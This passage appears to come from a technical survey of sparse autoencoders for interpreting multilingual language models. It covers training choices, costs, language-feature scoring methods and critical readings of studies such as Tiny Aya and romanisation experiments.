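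All three are free to download, and Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* page shows how to load an SAE in a few lines of code with SAELens, an open-source library. Qian and Scherrer used only released SAEs, for Gemma, Qwen and Llama, in their multilingual study.

SAEs trained on the base version of a model usually work acceptably on its chat version. He et al. trained SAEs on the base version of Llama, then applied them to the chat version's activations on 4,000 logged ChatGPT conversations. Replacing the activations at layer 15 with the SAE's reconstruction raised the chat model's loss by 0.090 nats, compared with 0.162 for the base model on ordinary text. They warn that chat text may be less sensitive to errors. Only the SAEs for the last layer did clearly worse.

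The main problem is that none of the three suites comes with a list of languages and their shares, so anyone who wants to use one for Tamil has to test it on Tamil. One test, which takes minutes, is to run a few hundred FLORES+ sentences per language through the model and the SAE and compare the reconstruction error in each language with the error in English. If the error is much larger in one language, labels for that language's features will describe only part of what the model represents.

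### Training one, step by step

The first step is to collect activations. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each token gives a vector of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each. That is about 8 kilobytes, compared with 2 bytes for the text itself by He and colleagues' estimate. Saving one layer's activations for 2.1 billion tokens would take about 17 terabytes. He and colleagues avoid this by generating activations during training. The language model fills a buffer, and the SAE draws from it in random order. When half the buffer has been used, the model refills it and the program reshuffles it. However, training a second SAE of a different width on the same layer requires generating the same activations again.

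Shuffling matters because tokens from one document have similar activations, and the same must be true of tokens from one language. A multilingual buffer should hold all the languages at once, or the SAE will adjust to one language for long stretches of training. Document length also matters. He et al. cut documents at 1,024 tokens. At the rates measured in *Tokenization Disparities as Infrastructure Bias*, that is about twenty sentences in Latin script but fewer than three in the Myanmar script, so the training data for an SAE would contain almost no long-range context in Burmese.

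The next choices are which activations to train on, which layer to take them from, and how wide to make the SAE. He et al. got the best reconstructions from the residual stream. An SAE has about 2 × d × M weights, where d is the length of the activation vector and M is the width. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is 268 million weights at a width of 32,768 and 1.07 billion at 131,072. The wider SAEs reconstruct better at the same L0 and learn new features, but more features also require more labels. One wider SAE had a feature for Brexit, whose closest match in the narrower SAE was a general feature for historical movements.

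The sparsity rule decides which features stay active. The penalty on the sum of feature strengths, described earlier, has a side effect, which is that it shrinks the strengths of the features it keeps. Newer SAEs mostly use one of three other rules:

- TopK keeps the k strongest features on every token.
- BatchTopK keeps the strongest features across a whole batch of tokens, k per token on average, so some tokens get more than others.
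- JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold and sets it to zero below that.

Suppose four features have strengths 5, 4, 3 and 0.5 on one token and 2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 on another. TopK with k = 2 keeps 5 and 4 on the first token, and 2 and 0.4 on the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest of the eight, which are 5, 4, 3 and 2. JumpReLU with every threshold at 1 keeps the same four. BatchTopK and JumpReLU can keep different numbers of features on different tokens, which in principle suits multilingual text better, because a fragment of a split word may need fewer features than a whole word. But the evidence doesn't clearly favour any one rule. Lamsiyah et al. report that BatchTopK reconstructs better than TopK and had mixed results against JumpReLU on a small Gemma model. He et al. train with TopK and then switch to a fixed threshold that leaves k features active on average, with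 almost no loss of quality.

Choosing k is hard because a larger value always allows a better reconstruction but can recover fewer of the true features. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test on artificial data with 128 known features, in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them at k = 20 and only 23.4% at k = 50.

Training is ordinary gradient descent, though He and colleagues found it useful to start k at 4,096 and lower it to 50 over the first tenth of training. Without this, many features stayed inactive for the first third of the run.

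### Checking the result

The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance,

EV = 1 − ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖²

where x is the activation and x̂ the reconstruction. In the earlier two-neuron example, the reconstruction of the French token was off by a tenth of its length, which gives an EV of 0.99. Some researchers divide by the variance around the average activation instead. That is a stricter test, so the two versions are not comparable. A second check is to put the reconstruction back into the model and see how much the loss rises.

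Both numbers should be computed separately for each language. Suppose 90% of the test tokens are English, with an EV of 0.90, and 10% are Burmese, with an EV of 0.40. If the activation vectors have similar norms in both languages, the overall EV is about 0.85, which looks fine despite the poor result for Burmese.

The standard checks on how often features fire also need adjusting. He et al. accept about 10% of features never firing in a sample of 100,000 tokens. Spread over 21 languages, that sample has fewer than 5,000 tokens per language, so a feature for an uncommon Maltese word would look dead. They also want fewer than 2% of features to fire on more than a tenth of tokens, and McDougall et al. added a penalty that removed such features completely. The penalty makes sense if features that fire this often are uninterpretable, but when English is a third of the training text, it also works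 against a feature for "English text", which fires on a third of the tokens. The SAE would probably have to split that feature into several narrower ones. In a corpus split evenly among 21 languages, a feature for one whole language fires on under 5% of tokens and avoids the penalty.

### English-only against multilingual training text

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compares SAEs trained on English Wikipedia with SAEs trained on equal shares of Wikipedia text in 21 languages, including English, Spanish, Chinese, Maltese and Tibetan. The researchers trained both sets for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B and kept everything else the same, including the JumpReLU rule, the width and the number of training steps.

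They judged each SAE by how well it could control the model's output language. They prompted the model in one language, such as German, to translate an English sentence, and intervened to try to make it answer in a different language, such as Arabic. They averaged each feature's strength over text in the target language and subtracted its average over the other languages. They then added a multiple of this difference to the feature strengths on each token, decoded the result and added back the original reconstruction error. The table gives the share of answers in the target language, followed by the score on COMET, a neural measure of translation quality. The released SAEs are from the first Gemma Scope and from Llama Scope.

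| Model and layer | 21-language SAEs | English-only SAEs | Released SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 6 | 0.0% / 4.1 | 0.0% / 4.1 | 74.4% / 49.6 |
| Gemma, layer 14 | 54.4% / 73.6 | 52.2% / 73.2 | 45.0% / 61.8 |
| Gemma, layer 23 | 24.3% / 58.2 | 21.7% / 55.3 | 25.3% / 44.2 |
| Gemma, layer 32 | 17.1% / 47.4 | 13.2% / 46.7 | 30.4% / 52.0 |
| Gemma, layer 40 | 0.0% / 9.3 | 0.0% / 8.3 | 0.1% / 13.3 |
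| Llama, layer 6 | 54.2% / 39.8 | 68.8% / 36.6 | 2.4% / 6.3 |
| Llama, layer 13 | 58.2% / 66.3 | 62.1% / 60.4 | 0.5% / 9.7 |
| Llama, layer 15 | 57.0% / 73.3 | 60.9% / 71.6 | 0.1% / 2.7 |
| Llama, layer 19 | 24.1% / 68.7 | 21.3% / 62.8 | 0.1% / 1.9 |
| Llama, layer 25 | 0.1% / 11.3 | 0.6% / 31.9 | 0.1% / 2.1 |

The figures in *Multilingual Steering by Design* only partly support its conclusion that multilingual SAEs consistently beat English-only ones on language accuracy and quality. At Gemma's best layer, 14, the multilingual SAE is ahead by 2.2 percentage points on language accuracy and 0.4 points on COMET, but slightly behind on SpBLEU, a version of BLEU that works across scripts (24.8 against 24.9). In Llama, the English-only SAEs produced the target language more often at layers 6, 13 and 15, though the multilingual ones gave better translations there. The quality gain of about six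 points at layer 13 is the strongest evidence for multilingual training.

A second test asked for summaries of 108 English news articles in five target languages. At layer 14 of Gemma, the multilingual SAE produced the target language in 48.3% of cases and the English-only SAE in 42.9%, but the released Gemma Scope SAE reached 57.7%. In Llama, the multilingual SAE was ahead at layer 13, by 66.3% to 59.3%, but behind at layer 15, by 30.5% to 44.5%.

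Llama Scope failed almost completely. The researchers link this to its features separating languages poorly, even less than the raw residual stream does, and attribute that to English-skewed training text and the design of the SAEs. The training text can't be the whole explanation, because their own English-only SAEs controlled Llama's language about as well as the multilingual ones. Translation scores this close to zero also suggest that the output broke down rather than continuing normally in the language of the prompt. Intervention strength was fixed for each model, so a weaker intervention might have worked better with Llama Scope.

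The comparison also tests SAEs only for steering. The intervention can use thousands of features at once, so it can work even if no single feature represents Arabic. Successful steering therefore doesn't show whether multilingual training makes individual features cleaner, which matters to anyone who wants to label them in 21 languages.

### Choosing a layer before training

The same study proposes a way to pick a layer without training any SAEs. For each language i, a researcher takes the average activation at a layer and subtracts the average over all the other languages, which gives a vector v_i. The correlations between every pair of these vectors form an N × N matrix, where N is the number of languages. If λ_1, …, λ_N are its eigenvalues (the amounts of variation along its main independent directions), the two scores are

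f = max λ_j / Σ λ_j

s = 1 − f

The researchers call f multilinguality and s separability. They choose the layers where f crosses 0.5, which is where f and s are equal. Finding these layers requires only one pass of the model over some translated sentences. In the residual stream, they selected layer 15 for Llama and layers 14 and 23 for Gemma.

They interpret f as a measure of what the languages have in common, which is doubtful. Each v_i is one language's difference from the others, so with equal amounts of text the vectors add up to zero and can't all point the same way. Take four languages, two with the vector u and two with −u. The eigenvalues are 4, 0, 0 and 0, so f is 1 and separability is 0, although the two pairs are far apart. If the four vectors instead point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, the eigenvalues are 4/3, 4/3, 4/3 and 0, and f is 1/3. So f is high when the languages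 differ mainly along one line, perhaps between Latin and other scripts, and low when they differ in many directions.

The rule could still work in practice. Layer 14 was clearly the best of the five Gemma layers in the translation table for the researchers' own SAEs, and layer 15 gave Llama's best COMET scores. Layer 23 was much weaker, with under a quarter of answers in the target language. The table covers only five layers per model, so layer 12 or 17 might have done better. The rule also applies only to switching languages. When the intervention reinforced the language of the prompt, Llama did best at its later layers and Gemma at its earlier ones.

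### What a run costs

Each of these SAEs took about 3 hours to train on one H100, a high-end data-centre processor. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, so training one SAE per layer on one choice of text would take about 126 H100-hours, or under $400 if an H100 rents for $3 an hour. Training only at layers 14 and 23 would take about 6 hours.

These runs were short, however. The study describes a corpus of 2.1 billion tokens, but 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens cover only about 123 million, or 6% of it. In the multilingual set, that is fewer than 6 million tokens per language. One full pass over the corpus would take 17 times as long, about 51 H100-hours per SAE and 2,150 for all 42 layers, or roughly $6,500 at the same price. Google DeepMind trained the first Gemma Scope on 4 to 16 billion tokens per SAE, and at this speed even 4 billion tokens would take almost 100 H100-hours per SAE. The short runs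 may also have affected the comparison, since an SAE trained on so little Tibetan had little chance to learn features for it.

A more efficient setup can lower these figures a good deal. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Partially Interpretable Features in Italian Small Language Models*, Bondielli, Passaro and Lenci trained SAEs for every layer of Minerva-1B, a one-billion-parameter model built for Italian. They say such SAEs had been lacking probably because there are few Italian models and because training SAEs and interpreting their features is expensive. Their run used 6 billion tokens of Italian web text, a width of 65,536 and TopK with k = 32. It took 200 hours on one A100, the generation before the H100, and the result takes up about 40 gigabytes.

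That is 33 hours per billion tokens for all the layers together. At the speed of the Gemma runs, training on a billion tokens at all 42 layers would take about 1,000 hours. Minerva is about a ninth of the size and has fewer layers, which explains much of the difference. Training all the layers in a single run probably helps too, because the language model then processes the text only once.

On 20 million tokens of Italian Wikipedia, 95% of the features fired at least once at layer 8, but only 85% did at layer 14 and 72% at layer 2. Bondielli and colleagues suggest that some never fired because Wikipedia is less varied than the web text they trained on. At layer 2, about 22% of the features fired on only one particular token, compared with about 3% at the other two layers, so the layer 2 features are more like a word list than a set of concepts.

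### Sharing SAEs between layers and models

Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so training one SAE for each layer repeats a lot of work. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) train one SAE for each group of similar layers. They measure the angle between the activations of every pair of layers and merge the closest layers into groups step by step. To choose the number of groups, they take the largest angular distance within each group, average these distances over the groups, and use the fewest groups that keep this average below 0.2.

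If A is the compute needed to generate the activations, T the compute to train one SAE, L the number of layers and G the number of groups, the saving is

1 − (A + G·T) / (A + L·T)

Compute falls by a smaller percentage than the number of SAEs, because A stays the same. In three Pythia models, it fell by 42.5% for the model with 160 million weights, 53.3% for the one with 410 million and 53.7% for the one with a billion. The share of variance left unexplained rose by about 1.5 percentage points, and labels were about as accurate as for ordinary SAEs. Training a smaller SAE for every layer with the same total compute gave worse reconstructions in all three models.

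If the saving carried over to Gemma-2-9B, the 126 hours would fall to about 60. But Ghilardi and colleagues tested only Pythia models, on the text those models were trained on, and grouping may be riskier with many languages. A group could mix the layers where Qian and Scherrer saw a sentence's content appear with the later layers where the output language was determined, and angles measured mostly on English text might not reveal this. Measuring the angles in several languages would take almost no extra compute.

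Layer-wise transfer is a related method from earlier work by the same group. It uses the weights of an SAE trained at one layer as the starting weights for the SAE at an earlier or later layer. *Group-SAE* describes this as a way to make training more efficient but gives no figure for the saving. McDougall and colleagues similarly start the SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3 from those for the base versions, which makes training converge faster.

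*SharedSAE* (2026) trains one dictionary for several language models, even if they have different tokenizers and vectors of different lengths. To add another model later, a researcher trains only that model's encoder, decoder and offsets and keeps the shared features frozen. Reusing the features' labels could save more money than the reduced training, since labelling often costs more. But because the features are frozen, a new model that handles Amharic well has no Amharic features to use if the first models couldn't handle Amharic.

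### Languages missing from the training text

An SAE trained on too little text in a language has the same problem. Training reduces the average error over the training tokens, so the SAE keeps a feature only if it reduces the error on those tokens. If a language is absent from the training text, leaving out a direction for it does not increase the error.

In the two-neuron example from earlier, suppose the training text had no Korean, so the SAE has features only for French, code and poetry. A Korean token then gives the activation (−1.2, −1.6). Its product with the French direction is −2, and with the other two it is 0. After the encoder subtracts 0.2, all three features are off, so the SAE returns (0, 0) and loses everything the model represented. Someone who searched these features for Korean would find none and might conclude that the model has no direction dedicated to Korean. In a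 real SAE, with thousands of dimensions, some features would usually respond, but they would have been learned from other languages, and their labels could be misleading.

Because an SAE has limited width, it can fail to learn features for a rare language even when the training data includes that language. For example, a Maltese feature might reduce the error by 4 units whenever it fires, but fire on only one token in 10,000, for an average benefit of 0.0004 per token. A feature that splits an English topic slightly more finely might reduce the error by only 0.01 but fire on a tenth of all tokens, for an average benefit of 0.001. Training would then favor the English feature. If Maltese text were 500 times as common, the Maltese feature's average benefit would be 0.2, far more than the English feature's.

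The simplest remedy is to give rare languages a larger share of the training text than they have on the web, as the 21-language corpus did, though the same number of tokens can hold different amounts of text in different languages. Lamsiyah and colleagues also list methods that change the training objective so that rare cases count for more. A wider SAE has room for more features, but width alone doesn't help with a language missing from the training text.

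## Sorting features into those tied to one language, to one script, and to none

The features of a trained SAE are unlabelled. To find those tied to a language, researchers run text in several languages through the model and the SAE, then compare each feature's activity across the languages. One of the two main scores for this measures how strongly a feature fires and the other how often, and they can give different results for the same feature.

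### Comparing how strongly features fire

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, score a feature for language L by a difference of averages:

ν(L) = μ(L) − (1/(K − 1)) Σ μ(j), summed over the languages j other than L

where μ is the feature's mean strength over all tokens of a language and K is the number of languages. They call this score monolinguality. For each language they rank all features by ν and treat the top few as that language's features, so the method produces a ranking and no total count.

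The method needs very little text. Deng and colleagues used 100 FLORES-200 sentences in each of ten languages, with the released Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs for the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. In most languages, one feature scored far above the rest, though sometimes a second also scored high. For example, feature 13788 at layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B was highly active on Chinese and hardly active on anything else.

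Because ν averages over the other languages, a feature shared by two closely related languages can rank high for both. Suppose a feature has a mean strength of 10 in French, 9 in Spanish and 0 in eight more languages. The average over the nine languages other than French is 1, so ν is 9 for French, and it is 7.9 for Spanish. In Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature is also one of the top two Spanish features at layers 7, 9, 10, 11, 14 and 15. The score also favours features with large values overall. A feature that averages 50 in Thai and 30 in every other language scores 20 for Thai, while one that averages 5 in Thai and 0 in every other language scores only 5.

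To test the top two features of each language, Deng and colleagues removed their directions from the residual stream at one layer:

x′ = x − d(d·x)

where d is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1. The model's loss rose much more on text in the target language than on other text, though by very different amounts at different layers. At some layers, removing both French features raised the French loss by more than the two separate removals added together. One explanation is that either feature alone can tell later layers that the text is French. Strictly, the test is of a direction and not of a feature, because the formula removes everything that lies along d, including what other features contributed to it.

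Another experiment shows that these features respond to context as well as to the current word. Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o write simple sentences that ended in a noun, then swapped the noun for its equivalent in another language. After a Spanish beginning, a French or Korean noun activated the Spanish feature more, and the feature for its own language less, than the same noun did alone. The shift was larger for French nouns than for Korean ones, and larger in deeper layers. The test was small, with only five base sentences per language, but it is a good reason to score features on whole sentences rather than word lists.

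### Comparing how often features fire

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) adapts LAPE, the entropy score for neurons, to SAE features and calls the resulting method SAE-LAPE. It computes the same entropy from p_k, the share of tokens in language k on which a feature is active.

LAPE's activity threshold, the 95th percentile of all activation shares, doesn't carry over. For SAE features it is only 0.0007, because so few of them are active at a time, so it excludes almost nothing. Andrylie and colleagues therefore keep a feature only if, in at least one language, it is active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the examples. The feature then belongs to every language for which

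p_k ≥ 0.5 × max p

and it is language-specific if it belongs to exactly one. A feature active on 40% of Turkish tokens and at most 15% of tokens elsewhere is specific to Turkish. If it were active on 20% of Bulgarian tokens, it would belong to both languages.

In Llama 3.2 1B, whose 16 SAEs have about 2.1 million features in total, this procedure found 540 features specific to one of 15 languages and 503 shared by several. The language-specific features and those shared by two to eight languages were mostly in the middle to late layers, while those shared by nine or more were mostly in the early to middle layers. Gemma 2 2B and 9B also had most of their language-specific features in the middle to late layers.

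The number of features per language depends heavily on the SAE. English makes up 74% of the documents used to train these SAEs, and German, Spanish, French and Italian make up the rest. All five have fewer specific features than the other ten languages. German has 13, for example, and Russian has 26. Andrylie and colleagues suspect that an SAE trained on plenty of English text learns finer-grained English features, which fail the 10% filter. If so, a language that was rare in the training data may have more "specific" features because it has only a few broad ones that fire on almost all text in that language.

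Suppressing one language's features affects the model, but not always mainly in that language. Andrylie and colleagues subtracted a tenth of each feature's maximum strength, at every token and in every layer, for one language at a time, and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. Suppressing the Portuguese features raised Portuguese perplexity by 484, from about 28, and raised it in the other languages by 0.9 to 11. Suppressing the Russian features raised perplexity more in Korean (by 2.2) than in Russian (by 1.0). They also doubled the amount subtracted and tested the model on XWinograd, where it chooses between two possible referents for a pronoun. Suppressing the Portuguese features lowered accuracy from 66% to 52% in Portuguese, but from 81% to 51% in English, which is close to guessing. Suppressing the French features changed almost nothing, even in French. When they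 intervened only in layers 3 to 13, most scores changed little.

Language identification is a less invasive test. For each text, Andrylie and colleagues counted how often the features of each language fired, over all tokens and layers, and chose the language with the highest count. They compared this with fastText, a small and widely used text classifier, on 15 languages of the WiLI-2018 dataset:

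| Classifier | Accuracy | Share of English texts recognised | Average share for the other 14 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 98.3% | 100% | 98.1% |
| SAE features, Gemma 2 2B | 92.4% | 9.8% | 98.3% |
| SAE features, Gemma 2 9B | 91.7% | 0% | 98.2% |
| LAPE neurons, Gemma 2 2B | 89.8% | 1.6% | 96.1% |
| LAPE neurons, Gemma 2 9B | 92.2% | 9.6% | 98.1% |

In Llama 3.2 1B, the SAE features scored slightly below fastText and the neurons did poorly. In the Gemma models, the whole gap between the SAE features and fastText comes from English, which has the fewest specific features of the 15 languages and so almost never has the highest count. The classifiers therefore usually label English texts as another language, and more than half of the texts that the 9B classifier labeled Turkish were not Turkish.

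The same bias explains an error in Llama, where a German sentence about the chess player Olga Girja, with her name also given in Cyrillic, was classified as Russian. Russian had twice as many features as German, and one of the Russian features fired on proper names in both scripts. Dividing each language's count by its usual value would be an obvious correction, but Andrylie and colleagues leave the problem for later work.

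Some of their features are active often in one language but strongly in another. One feature at layer 10 is specific to Turkish by frequency, but its strongest activations are on verb endings in Romance languages. A "Japanese" feature at layer 8 is strongly active on pieces of Bulgarian words. Deng and colleagues' score might well assign both features to other languages. Labels based on the strongest examples are misleading for the same reason. One Korean-specific feature is labeled as being about King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, but it must have been active in 98% of the Korean examples to pass the filter, and very few of those can have been about King Sejong.

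### Grammatical features that many languages share

Features that several languages share are harder to test, because a feature can fire in many languages without doing the same thing in each. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for features that represent known grammatical concepts, such as number, gender and tense. They used Llama-3-8B, which was trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, which was built for 23 languages.

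For each concept in each language, they trained a probe on the residual stream at layer 16, about halfway through the model, using sentences with annotated grammar. They also trained an SAE at the same layer on 250 million tokens of mostly English text. They then estimated how much each SAE feature affected each probe, with a method called attribution patching:

effect ≈ (∂m/∂a) × (a′ − a)

Here m is the probe's output, a is the feature's strength on a sentence with the concept, and a′ is its strength on a comparison sentence without it. The derivative measures how sensitive the probe is to the feature, so a few passes through the model give an estimate for every feature at once. In practice they used a slower, more accurate version and kept the 32 most influential features for each probe.

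The overlap between two languages' feature sets, measured as shared features divided by all distinct features, reached 50% for some concepts, or about 21 shared features for two sets of 32. Feature 22860 was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark gender. Overlap was about as high in Llama as in Aya, so a balanced training mix does not seem necessary for shared grammar.

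Brinkmann and colleagues called a feature multilingual if it was in the top 32 for at least two languages. This definition is loose, since a feature shared only by French and Spanish would qualify. Removing all the multilingual features lowered the average accuracy of Llama's probes to 61%, close to guessing. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of them lowered it to 64%, so most of the effect came from features that many languages share.

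Because the SAE was trained mostly on English, it may exaggerate how much languages share features. If it never learned a feature for Turkish plurals, for example, features it learned on English can activate in its place and will then look multilingual. Brinkmann and colleagues checked that the SAE reconstructed other languages well, but good reconstruction doesn't rule this out.

Their translation test is better evidence, because it changes what the model writes. They had Llama-3-8B translate sentences between English, French, German and Turkish while they fixed a single feature at a multiple of its maximum strength. The same plural feature should produce plural forms in every target language. Over 64 examples per setting, one feature was often enough to change the tense, number or gender of the translation, and it rarely changed the other two. For some concepts, one feature was often not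 enough. The right strength depended on the concept and the language, and some outputs degenerated. A few features that had a large effect on the probes had little effect on generation.

### Sorting every feature at one layer: Tiny Aya

Whereas Deng, Andrylie and Brinkmann and their colleagues each looked for a particular kind of feature, Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* (2026) sorts all the features in the dictionary. Tiny Aya is a 3.35-billion-weight model built from the start for more than 70 languages, with a balanced version called Global and three regional versions. The researchers trained one SAE for each version at layer 28 of 36, with 16,384 features and equal amounts of text in 61 languages. They then ran about 1,000 parallel FLORES-200 sentences per language through the SAEs.

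A feature counted as language-specific if at least 60% of its firing was in one language, script-specific if at least 50% was in one script, and universal if its firing was spread widely over scripts, with an entropy of at least 0.70. The remaining features counted as mixed.

| Version | One language | One script | Universal | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 226 | 975 | 12,504 | 2,640 |
| Fire (South Asia) | 233 | 717 | 12,909 | 2,504 |
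| Earth (Africa and West Asia) | 197 | 844 | 12,631 | 2,680 |
| Water (East and Southeast Asia) | 203 | 832 | 12,518 | 2,791 |

In Global, about 76% of the features are universal, 6% are script-specific and 1.4% are language-specific. One universal feature fires on ordinal numbers in six scripts. Others surely fire on many unrelated inputs. The researchers trained the SAE to use 64 features per token, but the thresholds it uses after training let through about 140. Some of the extra, weakly active features fire broadly and so count as universal. The 76% figure would probably be lower with 64 features per token.

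The first version of the count gave a very different result, with 752 of the 941 language-specific features (80%) assigned to Irish. This was because Irish activates far more features than other languages. An average Irish token has about 645 active features, compared with 398 for Welsh, 218 for Yoruba, 143 for English and 90 for Gujarati. The raw count therefore tends to assign a feature to Irish if it fires a little in many languages.

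To correct this, the researchers gave each language an equal firing budget. A natural way to write the correction is

q_k = (p_k / d_k) / Σ (p_j / d_j)

where q_k is language k's corrected share of the feature's firing, p_k is the share of tokens in that language on which the feature fires and d_k is the average number of features active per token there. Suppose a feature fires on 9% of Irish tokens, 4% of English tokens and nothing else. By raw rates, Irish has 9/13 of its firing, or 69%, and the feature counts as Irish. But it accounts for only 14 of every 100,000 firings in Irish, and for 28 of every 100,000 in English. With equal budgets, the Irish share is 33%, and the feature is no longer specific to Irish at all.

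The correction cut the number of language-specific features from 941 to 226, and the number specific to Irish from 752 to 93. A feature that fires only in Irish has an Irish share of 100% whatever the budget, so the correction can't remove it. The hundreds of Irish features that dropped out must therefore all have fired in other languages too. Irish and Welsh still account for 52% of the language-specific features, and 40 of the 61 languages have one or none.

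Nobody knows why Irish is so dense. The tokenizer doesn't seem to explain it, since density has only a weak negative correlation (−0.16) with how finely the tokenizer splits text across the 61 languages. Counting active features per character changes the order considerably. Gujarati rises from last place to the middle, with about 74 per character against about 30 for European languages, while Irish stays far ahead at 223. The SAE may also be reconstructing Irish with many weak features. The published explained variance of 0.95 covers all languages together, so it would be worth computing for Irish alone.

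The counts of language-specific features in these studies are much closer per language and layer than as shares of all features, which are 1.4% in Tiny Aya and 0.03% in Llama 3.2 1B. Andrylie and colleagues' 540 features come to just over two per language at each layer. Tiny Aya has just under two per language at layer 28 if Irish and Welsh are left out, and Deng and colleagues found that the top one or two features stood out from the rest. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the studies' definitions differ, but it suggests that an SAE represents a language's identity with a handful of features rather than hundreds.

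Cohere Labs also tested whether these features reflect the quality of the text, using 30 Thai answers from Global. One answer, written in perfect Thai, wrongly described Ayutthaya, the old Thai capital, as an Indian television actress. The activity of the Thai features barely correlated with quality (0.05, 95% confidence interval −0.31 to 0.41), though 30 answers are only enough to rule out a strong relationship. On this evidence, the Thai features indicate little more than that the model is writing Thai.

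The study is also limited to a single layer, SAE width and training run, and the researchers did not vary the thresholds of 60%, 50% and 0.70. Six African languages (Hausa, Igbo, Shona, Wolof, Xhosa and Zulu) were missing from the SAE's training text, which makes the results for Earth, the African version, especially uncertain. The four versions have similar counts, but each SAE has its own unrelated list of features, so the counts can't show whether regional training created new features or reused old ones. The automatic labels are also noisy. For example, a feature labelled as Japanese politeness fired most strongly on a Tamil token. The researchers therefore relied only on labels they had checked by hand, such as those for a feature for the Javanese relative pronoun *sing* and another that fires on nearly all Thai text.

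### Language or script

That last feature is listed as a detector of Thai script, but the data don't show whether it responds to the script or the language, because Thai is the only language in the comparison that uses Thai letters. Separating the two requires Thai text written in another script.

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (April 2026), Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues romanised text to separate script from language. They converted FLORES+ sentences in eleven languages, including Hindi, Urdu, Russian, Chinese and Korean, to Latin letters, making versions with and without accents and other diacritics. For each version, they selected language-associated neurons with LAPE and features with SAE-LAPE in two Llama and two Gemma models with one to nine billion weights.

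The units for a language in its own script and the units for it in Latin letters usually had an overlap below 0.3, measured as shared units divided by all distinct units. The romanised units had close to zero overlap with the units for English, so the model doesn't simply process romanised Hindi as English. The overlap between scripts stayed low in all layers, whereas different token vectors would explain a low overlap only in the first ones. In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap for neurons peaked at about 0.3 around layer 9, and the overlap for SAE features stayed low and flat. The larger models showed the same split even though they could translate romanised text reasonably well, so a failure to understand the text doesn't explain it.

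Verma and colleagues found that shuffling the words within each sentence had much less effect. Languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese and Thai, often kept an overlap above 0.7. Some languages in Latin script lost more of their SAE features, perhaps because those features distinguish similar languages by short sequences of words. Most of the selected units evidently respond to characters and words and depend little on syntax.

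The study often describes sets as "disjoint", which is too strong for these results. If two sets are equally large, an overlap of 0.3 means that 46% of each set is in the other. The procedure probably also lowers the overlap. LAPE scores a unit relative to the other languages in the comparison, and here all of them changed script together. A neuron can therefore drop out of the Hindi set because it has started to fire on romanised Marathi, even if its response to Hindi is the same. The effect is visible in English, where romanisation changes almost nothing in the text but some English neurons are still selected only in the native-script run.

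Verma and colleagues also probed the units for typological information, such as a language's family, syntax and sound system. They fitted a separate linear model to each unit and tested it on languages left out of the fit. Units selected in both scripts predicted these properties best, but neurons still selected after a shuffle had no such advantage over those that weren't. Family could already be predicted from early layers, and sound systems mainly from the deepest ones. So the model encodes some information about the language itself, most strongly in the units that don't depend on script.

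To test causation, they changed sets of neurons and measured perplexity relative to the unmodified model. For the romanisation sets, they replaced activations on Hindi text with English averages, and activations on English text with Hindi averages. For the shuffling sets, they set activations to zero. Random sets of the same size gave perplexity ratios between 0.95 and 1.06.

| Neurons changed | Hindi, Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi, Llama-3-8B | English, Llama-3.2-1B | English, Llama-3-8B |
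|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected in both scripts | 1.05 | 1.06 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Selected in native script only | 0.31 | 7.74 | 1.50 | 0.82 |
| Selected with and without shuffling | 2.79 | 4.35 | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| Selected without shuffling only | 1.08 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

The 0.31 came from the smaller model switching to fluent English, which it predicts more easily, and not from an improvement in Hindi. Zeroing the Hindi neurons that survive shuffling made the model mix Devanagari and Latin letters within single words.

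Verma and colleagues conclude that generation depends most on units that stay stable when the surface of the text changes. The shuffling results for Hindi support this, but the romanisation results suggest the opposite, since the neurons selected in both scripts hardly mattered for generation and the ones tied to native script mattered a great deal. The table does clearly show that many "Hindi" neurons help the model write Devanagari.

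Other evidence suggests that a model's representations of one language in different scripts still have much in common. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) found that native and romanised versions of Hindi and Arabic sentences become easier to tell apart in later layers. But they could switch the script of the model's answer by adding one direction per layer, which mostly preserved the meaning. A study of Serbian in its two alphabets also found that many of the same features fire for both. These findings are compatible with the low overlap in the romanisation study, because Verma and colleagues compared only units selected for being tied to a language. If three quarters of all features are universal, as in Tiny Aya, two scripts can share most of their active features and still have few language-specific ones in common.

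A feature that passes one of these tests for Hindi is thus a feature for Hindi in Devanagari, relative to the other languages in the comparison. Calling it "Hindi-specific" without these qualifications implies that it also works on the romanised Hindi that many people type, and present evidence suggests it often doesn't.

### Checks before calling a feature language-specific

If the average number of active features per token differs between languages by more than a few percent, the firing rates need to be scaled to the same total in every language before any features are counted. This takes one division per feature and language. Tiny Aya's first count skipped this step and missed three quarters of the language-specific features. Any classifier that adds up firings needs a similar correction for the number of features each language has.

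As with neurons, the text should be parallel, to rule out differences in topic or style. Andrylie and colleagues combined three datasets, and some languages had three times as many examples as others. Two of their English features distinguish conversation from formal writing, so we learn little from them about English as a language. But parallel text can make features look more universal than they are, as Cohere Labs points out, because the same names and Latin-script technical terms appear in every language of FLORES-200.

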